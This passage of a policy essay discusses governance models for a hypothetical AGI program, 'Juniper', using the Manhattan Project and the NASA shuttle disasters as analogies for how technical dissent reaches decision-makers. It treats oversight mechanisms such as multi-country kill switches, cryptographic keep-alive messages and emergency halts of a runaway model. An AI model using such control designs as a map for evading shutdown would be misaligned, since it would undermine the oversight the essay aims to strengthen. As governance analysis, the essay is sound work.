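Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI companies. He compares it to the program that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies paid part of the cost and got levels of access that depended on what they contributed. That program is notorious for delays and overspending.

He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, using his own judgment rather than measurements. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. One of his better arguments is that a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack under an allied project, because an American president would find it hard to persuade several allies and companies to join one in secret.

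But Belfield doubts that the allies would get votes. He thinks consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by funding would all risk gridlock or leave the US outvoted. He expects the US government to decide after consulting its partners, who could object or leave.

Allies' threat to leave is strongest early on, when the program still needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips and allied money. It is much weaker once the model works. Despite the Quebec Agreement, the United States denied Britain access to the atomic bomb after the war. Allies that wanted lasting influence over Juniper would have to secure it in a written agreement, and preferably have it built into the hardware, before the main training run.

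### Shares in a private company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. Some shares might carry one vote and others a thousand, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the more powerful ones. The host government could still block unsafe development, but it would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom calls this a kind of dual veto because both the company and the state would have real power. Most versions of the plan would not be state-led, and he offers it partly as a reason not to create a state-led program.

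Bostrom argues that an AGI project with foreign shareholders would be fairer than a purely American national project, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's people. On the Gini index, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts global stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and control of the American project at 0.96, even if every American had an equal say. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under foreign shareholding, though he thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives.

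Bostrom is counting on rich and powerful shareholders having a personal reason to resist a government takeover, but they would have less reason to resist a risky, profitable release. The two vetoes would also be least independent at the most dangerous time. Bostrom admits that regulation could not keep up with very rapid progress, so the company and the government might have to work unusually closely together, and much would depend on the few people in key positions.

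### National laboratories under democratic control

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that if the two companies failed financially, the government should turn them into publicly owned laboratories, with Congress overseeing the research. Local or regional utilities would run the data centers and charge regulated prices. Such a failure looks remote for now, since Anthropic went public in November in the biggest initial public offering ever, according to the Associated Press.

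Schneier and Sanders were more concerned with advertising, waste and public access than with coups, and they call the pursuit of AGI fanciful and antisocial. Still, separating the researchers from the computing power could be useful in an AGI program. If several regional bodies owned the data centers, the laboratory's director would need their cooperation to run ten thousand copies of Juniper.

Public ownership alone would not divide power. A federal agency normally answers to the president, and one reader of Schneier's blog objected that the current administration would use the laboratories for authoritarian control. Congress would have to write protections against such use into the law creating the public laboratories. Schneier and Sanders would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let those who disliked it leave, so the laboratories could lose the people who understood the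 models best.

### The price of extra vetoes

Each additional government with access gives spies another place to work. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed atomic secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, though several Americans did so too. To limit this risk, he would keep the computers in the United States and have American agencies guard them. That would improve security but leave the allies with little physical power to stop a president. Forethought accepts a greater security risk in return for a stronger check on the president.

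Vetoes also slow decisions. Nine governments might take weeks to settle Aschenbrenner's choice about a three-month delay, and China could use those weeks. This would matter little if the program had a comfortable lead, and a coalition that pooled its chips and money might have a larger lead than the United States alone. If the lead were a few months, members would be tempted to let Washington decide everything.

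Emergency halts are harder to design, because the danger could come from the model or from a government. If Juniper itself becomes dangerous, the night engineer can't call nine capitals before shutting it down. But a government trying to seize the project could order the engineer not to shut it down. Foreign kill switches make sense in that case, but any one of them could also be used by mistake or under pressure. If each of nine switches had an independent 1 percent chance a year of causing a wrongful shutdown, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown a year would be almost 9 percent.

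To reduce this risk, Bostrom suggests giving each country a cryptographic key. Each would regularly send a signed message to the data centers, which would keep running only if enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines, so no single government could blackmail the others. The scheme would be far too slow to stop a runaway model, so the engineer would still need a separate switch.

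Deadlock is safest when it leaves a dangerous system switched off. It is much less safe if Juniper is already running and someone finds a flaw in its specification, because the members would have to agree on a repair. They could let engineers install a temporary fix immediately, which would expire after ten days unless enough members approved it.

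## How much say the bomb's scientists had over its use

Scientists would have a place in all four arrangements, even the one in which the president decides everything. The camps disagree about whether the people who understand a system best should have a say in how others use it, and whether they would get one in practice. The Manhattan Project is the best-documented test. Its physicists understood the atomic bomb far better than the officials above them, and the surviving memos record who made which decision, sometimes with the exact date. This evidence is an analogy, since a bomb is not an AI system.

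### Who ran the Manhattan Project

President Franklin Roosevelt limited decisions about the bomb to very few people. According to the Department of Energy, from late 1941 a Top Policy Group was mainly responsible for broad policy. Its members were Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and two science administrators, the engineer Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant.

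The working scientists had narrower jobs. Research leaders such as Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence were in theory responsible only for their own divisions, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official 1945 account.

General Leslie Groves took command of the bomb project for the Army in September 1942 and soon controlled construction, contracts and security. A Military Policy Committee chaired by Bush supervised him. That December, Bush (1942) reported to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall in *Present Status and Future Program*. He asked for at least $315 million and, when the time came, for the president's instructions on what the bomb would mean for relations with other countries after the war.

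Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos and answered to Groves. The Military Policy Committee's *Minutes of Meetings* from the spring of 1943, more than two years before Hiroshima, show how far he was from policy decisions. The committee heard that reviewers wanted to give him an administrative officer and move one of his staff to New York. Then, with no laboratory scientist in the room, Bush, Conant, Groves, an admiral and another general discussed where to use the first bomb. Most of them favored the Japanese fleet at Truk, an island base in the Pacific. One suggested Tokyo, but the others wanted a target where a bomb that failed to explode would sink in water too deep for easy salvage. They preferred a Japanese target to a German one partly because they thought Japan would learn less from a failed bomb.

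Roosevelt sometimes bypassed even Bush, who had about as much access as any technical expert could hope for. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed, in *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". They rejected a proposal to tell the world about it and seek international control, and ordered enquiries into the activities of Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had been promoting that idea. Bush learned of the agreement afterwards and complained in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt had negotiated without his American advisers and seemed to have thought the matter only partway through.

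### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The scientists did have the last word on whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that could spread the reaction until it had burned the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon dismissed the idea, but Teller had Emil Konopinski examine it in detail. Teller, Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in report LA-602, which they finished in 1946, a year after the first test.

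The calculation compares how fast very hot air gains energy from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with how fast it loses energy through radiation. The air's electrons give off this radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The safety factor is the ratio of losses to gains. As long as it stays above 1, the air cools faster than fusion heats it, and the reaction dies out.

The three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided. Even so, the air always lost more energy than the reactions produced, though the safety factor fell to about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters. The Nagasaki bomb was about six cubic meters, based on the dimensions in Burr (2005), *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World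 War II*. In that much air, collisions between the radiation and the hot electrons would also carry off still more energy.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicists' reassuring conclusion. They were more cautious in their last paragraph, where they admitted that the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations", and called for more work. Their report uses pessimistic assumptions and states what they could not check, and a board would want both in Juniper's safety case.

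In a better-known version of the story, Compton is supposed to have decided that the project should stop if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was greater than about three in a million. This version comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him. In her telling, he thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. The evidence for the number is thin. Clark (2001) repeats it in an online message, *Igniting the atmosphere ref*, but admits to having forgotten where it came from. LA-602 gives no probability, and a safety factor of 1.6 cannot be converted into three chances in a million. Bethe also remembered no such odds. In a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314, a contributor to a physics forum, he said Konopinski's work had shown ignition to be impossible and had settled the question.

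If Compton did set a threshold, one physicist chose how much risk of extinction everyone on Earth should bear. Officials don't seem to have offered a figure. The physicist Robert Serber later recalled that the worry was mentioned in a document sent to Washington, where someone would occasionally notice it and ask the scientists about it again.

This episode is some evidence for leaving safety decisions with developers, because the bomb's scientists found the danger themselves and understood it better than anyone else could have. But they did so without the outside checks that supporters of developer control now propose. It also helped that Bethe could test Teller's idea with a physics calculation, and that an error could have killed him too. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the chance of losing control of an AI system, so Juniper's developers could disagree for years without either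 side making an identifiable mistake.

### The Interim Committee

Harry Truman became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945. Early the next month, with Truman's approval, Stimson formed the Interim Committee to recommend how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy after the war. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* lists Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton, Arthur's brother, among the committee's members. Other members included Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, a State Department official and James Byrnes, the future secretary of state. Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Enrico Fermi formed a Scientific Panel, which advised the committee but had no vote. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History suggests that officials created the panel partly to calm scientists who were uneasy about military use.

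On May 31, Lawrence proposed demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before using it. The others objected that the bomb might fail, that Japan might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of a surprise attack. The committee then settled on a suggestion from Conant, a scientist, to bomb what the Department of Energy calls a "dual target", a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

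Other scientists had already been helping with the details. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves's Target Committee included the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist William Penney, who estimated the bomb's effects. The committee listed Kyoto, Japan's old capital, among the best targets, but Stimson, a lawyer, removed it. Some scientists therefore had a great deal of influence over how the military used the bomb, which they gained by joining committees that assumed it would be used and by giving advice that suited that plan.

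### Dissent in Chicago

Many of the scientists who objected worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which developed the process for making plutonium. By mid-1945 the laboratory had nearly finished its main wartime job, and its staff had time to think about what would happen next. On June 2, Compton briefed them on the Interim Committee's views. They responded by forming their own committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate.

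Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, opposed a surprise attack on Japan. They recommended showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island, because they thought a sudden attack would make international control much harder. Without such control, they expected a nuclear arms race to begin no later than the morning after the bomb was first shown to exist. They wrote in the preamble that scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on policy, but that they could not avoid discussing it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, describes how the public could not read the report until 1946, and then only in a version that censors had cut.

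Stimson's office sent the question to the Scientific Panel, whose four physicists replied on June 16 in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They reported that their fellow scientists disagreed among themselves. The panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It then disclaimed any "special competence" in political, social or military problems. That disclaimer fits awkwardly with the advice, since judging whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender required knowledge of Japanese politics.

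On June 21 the Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation. Burr notes that it also wanted to revoke the mutual-consent clause of the Quebec Agreement, which gave Britain a formal veto. The clause was still in force when Britain consented in early July, after Washington had made the main decisions. This is discouraging for those who would divide power among allies, because Washington had come to regard the veto as a nuisance and Britain did not use it.

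In July, Compton had Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, poll the scientists there. Daniels (1945) reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that 150 people voted, about two-thirds of the academic staff he had included. Voters chose whichever of five options was closest to their own view.

| Option in the poll | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender" with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
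| "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before "full use" | 69 | 46% |
| Hold an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

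The result depends on how one reads the most popular option. A "military demonstration in Japan" might mean destroying an isolated base, or it might mean destroying a city and then pausing. Combining that option with the one above it gives 61 percent in favor of military action in Japan, while combining it with the one below gives 72 percent in favor of a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. Compton told the Army that he also preferred the most popular option. The Army could read this as support for its plans, though only 15 percent had chosen immediate use in whatever way the military found most effective.

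Leo Szilard, the physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start the project, tried to reach the president directly. That spring he had taken a memorandum to Byrnes, who refused to pass it on. In July he circulated an appeal against using the bomb at all, then softened it to win more signatures. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers at the Chicago laboratory asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. They addressed him as commander-in-chief and didn't dispute that the decision was his.

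*Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) traces the petition's path through the official channels that Groves insisted on. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August and then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant marked it secret and filed it. Neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. On July 25, before Groves forwarded the petition, the military had issued the order to bomb Japan.

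Secrecy also limited how many people could sign. Most workers didn't know they were making a bomb, and at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, the authorities stopped the petition because its wording implied that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, telling him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Oppenheimer himself had advised on the bomb's use a few weeks earlier. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened.

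Groves, meanwhile, was looking for a way to punish Szilard. On July 4, he wrote to Churchill's science adviser to ask about the adviser's meeting with Szilard (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). After the war, someone drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", probably to retaliate. Few of the signers continued in weapons work, because they either could not get a clearance or did not want to do the work.

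This should trouble supporters of presidential command, even those who think Truman was right to use the bomb. The signers accepted his authority and went through the prescribed channel, but the officer who most wanted to go ahead controlled that channel. If Juniper's engineers could reach the president only through the manager responsible for the schedule, that manager might not pass on their objections.

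Bard had much more direct access, since he sat on the Interim Committee. His June 27 *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (Bard, 1945) proposed warning Japan two or three days before the attack. American envoys could meet Japanese representatives on the China coast, tell them something about the bomb and give whatever assurances Truman chose about the emperor. Bard thought nobody could estimate the chance of success, and wrote that "the only way to find out is to try it out". The memo reached Stimson, but the plan didn't change. Historians disagree about whether Bard also raised the idea with Truman in person. Burr cites evidence that he did, along with Bard's later denial and White House logs that support the denial.

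A binding safety board might not have stopped the bombing. If the Interim Committee had held a veto, most of its members would have voted to proceed, and apparently all four scientific advisers would have too. Supporters who want to rely on such a board have to choose members who will look for reasons to refuse, which is a political choice.

### What Truman decided

Burr describes a disagreement among historians over whether Truman made a decision in the usual sense. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he chose among real alternatives. Barton Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb, and Robert Norris says Truman's decision was not to override existing plans.

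Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* collects documents that make the last two readings plausible. Truman's first full briefing on the bomb lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves had prepared a 23-page report for it, and recalled that Truman kept interrupting and said he didn't like to read papers. Groves later said that no formal paper from the president had named a target and a date. On July 25, Truman wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. Most scholars think he was deceiving himself or writing for posterity, but Wellerstein argues that he sincerely misunderstood what Hiroshima was. Truman also may not have known that the second bomb would follow within days of the first.

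Truman intervened most clearly on August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had told Marshall that another bomb would be ready within about a week, and Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to use it "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Presidential control of nuclear weapons, which Aschenbrenner treats as a model for AGI, began in practice with this order, after both bombings.

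The events of August 1945 therefore partly support the case for presidential authority. The president could stop the program in an afternoon once he understood what it was doing, and no general could overrule him. But plans that committees had made in 1943 and 1945 went ahead by default until he intervened. If Juniper's managers planned its internal deployment and told the president only that it was on schedule, the president might never realize there was a decision to make.

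### The hydrogen bomb

Scientists had more success after the war, when they could argue in public. They lobbied against a bill that would have left the Army with a large role in atomic energy. In 1946 Congress gave control of the field to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. A General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the commission on technical matters.

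The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. The Interim Committee had estimated in 1945 that the American lead would last three to ten years, and it lasted four. Teller, Lawrence and others now wanted a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

When the advisory committee met at the end of October, all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon. Their report of October 30 put the chance of success within five years at better than even, but warned that making its fuel would take reactor capacity away from ordinary atomic bombs. Their main objection was moral. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily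 an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one.

The Atomic Energy Commission split over whether to start a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed one, as did Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, who had written the official history of the wartime bomb project. Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean supported one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also wanted the weapon.

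Truman gave the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal, none of whom was a scientist. Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' arguments to Truman without waiting for the other two. On January 31, 1950, the three recommended going ahead, although Lilienthal told Truman he had grave doubts. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. According to a later account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon and, when the three men said yes, replied that he had no choice. He announced that day that work on the weapon would continue, citing his responsibility as commander in chief.

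One can defend the decision with the usual argument for presidential authority, that the experts had strong views about genocide and Soviet intentions but no special right to decide such matters for the country. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or as weakness. But Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the United States could have waited without much danger, because the Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until 1955.

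Supporters of a binding board can point out that the government's own experts unanimously opposed the program and most of the commissioners agreed with them, yet this delayed it by only three months. If the president had needed the Commission's consent, the crash program would not have gone ahead in 1950. That requirement would also have satisfied those who want several powers to agree.

But a veto might not have lasted. In 1950, new calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that the design Teller favored would probably fail. In early 1951, Ulam and Teller found a design that worked. Oppenheimer later called it "technically sweet", and most of the advisory committee's technical objections disappeared within months. The United States tested the design in November 1952. A board that had refused on technical grounds would have had to reverse itself in 1951 or switch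 to moral arguments, which the scientists lacked the authority to make.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the government. In November 1953, William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they investigated. Nichols, who had carried Szilard's petition to Groves and now managed the Commission's daily work, sent Oppenheimer the formal charges in December. Most of them were about his past ties to Communists, many of which Groves had known about when he hired him. Another was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision.

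Oppenheimer published his answer, *Oppenheimer Replies* (1954), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A three-member board heard the case that spring and found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority wrote that his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future role. On June 29, 1954, the Commission, now under Strauss, upheld the result four to one, with Smyth dissenting. The commissioners in the majority said they relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations rather than his opinions, and he had lied to security officers during the war. In 2022 the Energy Department vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

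Scientists at the time could reasonably conclude that honest advice might end their careers if officials later disliked it. Some may have kept quiet as a result, though it is hard to know how often this happened.

The case also shows a weakness in the plans for an expert board. Congress could forbid the president to remove Juniper's board members without good cause, but the members would still need security clearances to read a safety case. If the president's appointees could withdraw those clearances, they could silence a member without dismissing them. The law creating the board would need to deal with this, perhaps by letting an independent panel make the final decision on members' clearances.

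### How far the comparison holds

Officials often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds one useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. A president can launch nuclear weapons alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. Unlike a missile, which does its damage directly, a released model does much of its damage later, when people misuse it. Gibbons cites two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

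Her objection matters most for outside release. Stimson could take Kyoto off a list, but no official could review every use of a public model and veto the bad ones. The comparison works better early in a secret program, when the model stays inside the laboratory and a few people decide what it does. Even then, Gibbons's worry about single individuals applies as much to Juniper's president as to a chief executive, so moving the decision into government would not remove that worry.

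The legal setting also differs. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* points out that the government owned the atomic bomb and built it to win a war Congress had declared, while today's Genesis Mission relies on private partners in peacetime. War made secrecy and obedience easier to justify in 1945. A president who demanded them now would probably meet more resistance from staff, shareholders and courts.

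Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects more generally that historical analogies comfort people because the story usually has a tolerable ending that everyone already knows. For example, the question of whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere reads as a story about careful physicists because the atmosphere did not burn, and nobody would have survived to draw the opposite lesson if it had.

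It is also debatable how powerless the scientists were. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues that they had considerable influence, and therefore responsibility. This is most convincing for the period before the bomb worked, when the project could not do without them. Very few used that leverage. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after it became clear that Germany would not have a bomb, and the work went on without him. Others organized only after Hiroshima. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), scientists who had built the first bombs founded the federation in November 1945, three months after the bombing.

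CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* praises the Army for building and securing the places where the scientists worked, and proposes a similar role for it in AI. In 1945, though, the officers who guarded the laboratories also controlled who could talk to the president. If the Army guarded Juniper's data center, it would be safer for someone else to handle the engineers' messages to the president.

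AI developers may keep their leverage longer than the physicists did. Once Los Alamos had delivered its bombs, an aircrew could drop them without a physicist's permission. A model needs engineers to repair and update it as long as it is in use, at least until it can do that work itself. The engineers' design choices also affect its use much more directly. Juniper's engineers could train it to refuse an unlawful order, whereas Oppenheimer had no way to design a bomb that would not explode over a city. They would have some power over deployment even without a vote, and officials who wanted to remove that power would have to control the training as well as the finished model.

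## Whether technical dissent reaches the person who decides

Technical warnings should have a better chance of reaching the person who decides than the atomic scientists' petitions of 1945 did. Officials could tell those scientists that how to use a weapon was none of their business, but they can't easily say that to an engineer who thinks a machine will fail, because judging the machine is the engineer's job. NASA provides the best evidence on whether such warnings get through. It is a state program that relies on contractors to build its hardware, it lost two space shuttles after engineers raised concerns, and investigators reconstructed who had told whom about them. This evidence is again by analogy, but Juniper's laboratory would have a similar chain of people between a contractor's engineer and the official who decides.

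### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints against burning gas. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama oversaw the boosters and reported to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from Houston. Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore, the headquarters official at the top of the chain of command for launches.

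On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall as low as 18°F overnight. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers presented charts to Marshall's managers by telephone at 8:45 p.m. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching unless the O-rings were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985.

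Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, had inspected the boosters from that flight. He found that hot gas had got past the first of two O-rings in a joint and turned the grease "jet black." Cold rubber is stiff, and he compared sealing a joint with it to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed a fraction of a second too late, the second might not seal at all.

Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when the others asked him to.

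The flight records contained stronger evidence than the engineers presented. After the accident, investigators compared all the earlier flights, including those with no O-ring damage. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300 (35 ways to choose four flights from the seven, out of 10,626 ways to choose four from all 24). This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the investigators chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Still, a chart of all 24 flights would have been harder to dismiss than photographs of grease. The engineers had only an afternoon to prepare, and dissenters often need time and data as much as they need a hearing.

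Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineering official, said he was appalled by it but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He later accepted that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, but said people had taken the remark out of context.

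Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they realized they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. One of Marshall's managers asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

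Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night the company was trying to prove instead that they would fail, and it couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, noted that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of them held. Forty years later, Brian Russell, who worked on the O-rings at Thiokol, recalled in an NPR story that the engineers had been warning of a much higher risk. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that an AGI safety board should withhold approval when the evidence is inconclusive, Thiokol's first presentation would have been enough to stop the launch.

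### Who never heard

Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, had suggested early that evening that someone warn Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the commission that he had decided against it himself. Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich, but talked about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the discussion had resolved it. Lucas was outside the launch chain and told nobody above him.

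Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they hadn't known about Thiokol's objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

Mulloy defended his silence by saying that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, that the contractor had signed a recommendation to launch, and that managers at his level settled many problems without telling Aldrich. Any large program has to work this way to some extent, because its director doesn't have time to consider every doubt.

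But Mulloy and his colleagues had been filtering out this problem for months. After O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on later launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing. Marshall also didn't classify O-ring erosion as an "anomaly", so its staff filed none of the reports that would have alerted Aldrich to it.

The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. That is plausible, though the officials who later testified that they would have stopped the launch had an obvious reason to say so. Juniper's safety board could face the same problem even with a binding veto. If the laboratory's director could label a strange test result as normal behavior, the board might approve the model without hearing about the result.

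### Three requests for a picture of Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after liftoff and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't see how much damage it had done. Military cameras might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit, and engineers tried three routes to get a picture.

Bob Page, who led the group that studied launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, and Hale contacted the Defense Department. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, a NASA manager in Houston, who made a similar inquiry. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, emailed his engineering manager to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help.

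Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, learned from Austin that people were asking about pictures. She asked other managers whether they had a formal requirement for the pictures. None did, so she ended the effort, which stopped the first two requests. She didn't ask Rocha's team, which wanted the pictures. Rocha's request got no further than his manager, who told him the program was not seeking outside help.

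Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads. On February 1 Columbia broke up during reentry, killing its crew of seven.

Rocha's team was in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers. It needed pictures to show that the wing was badly damaged, but managers wanted stronger evidence of that damage before they would ask for pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA already had enough information during the flight to work out what the foam had done, so a better analysis, or managers more willing to believe bad news, might have made the pictures unnecessary.

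The board also investigated the effect of a deadline. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that date. Senior officials denied that there was undue pressure, but many workers disagreed, and the board found that the evidence supported them. The date had been realistic when NASA set it in 2001, but it stayed the same after delays used up the spare time.

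In the fall of 2002, as the schedule tightened, another flight lost foam from the same area of the tank. For the first time, managers classified such a loss as an "action" instead of the more serious "In-Flight Anomaly", much as Marshall had done with O-ring erosion. The board concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam. If a president had promised Juniper by a certain month, the laboratory could face similar pressure even if no one ordered it to ignore a risk.

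### NASA's formal dissent process

*Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), recounts that NASA created a safety reporting system after Challenger and a process for resolving dissent after Columbia. NASA also gave its engineering and safety offices authority separate from that of project managers.

To use NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a dissenter must have a sound rationale, judge the issue important enough for higher managers to review, and specifically ask them to record and resolve it. Thinking that another option would be better doesn't count. Managers must then document their decision, send it to the dissenter and add it to the project's permanent record, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal one level at a time, up to the agency's Administrator. NASA renamed the process "Formal Dissent"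 in 2020, according to training slides from NASA (2023).

This would have suited Rocha, who had more than a week and needed permission to go over his manager's head, better than Boisjoly, who had one night. An engineer in Boisjoly's position needs something faster, such as a right to speak directly to the launch director, or the power to halt a run, a power Hastings-Woodhouse would give to an AGI project's technical staff.

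### Starliner

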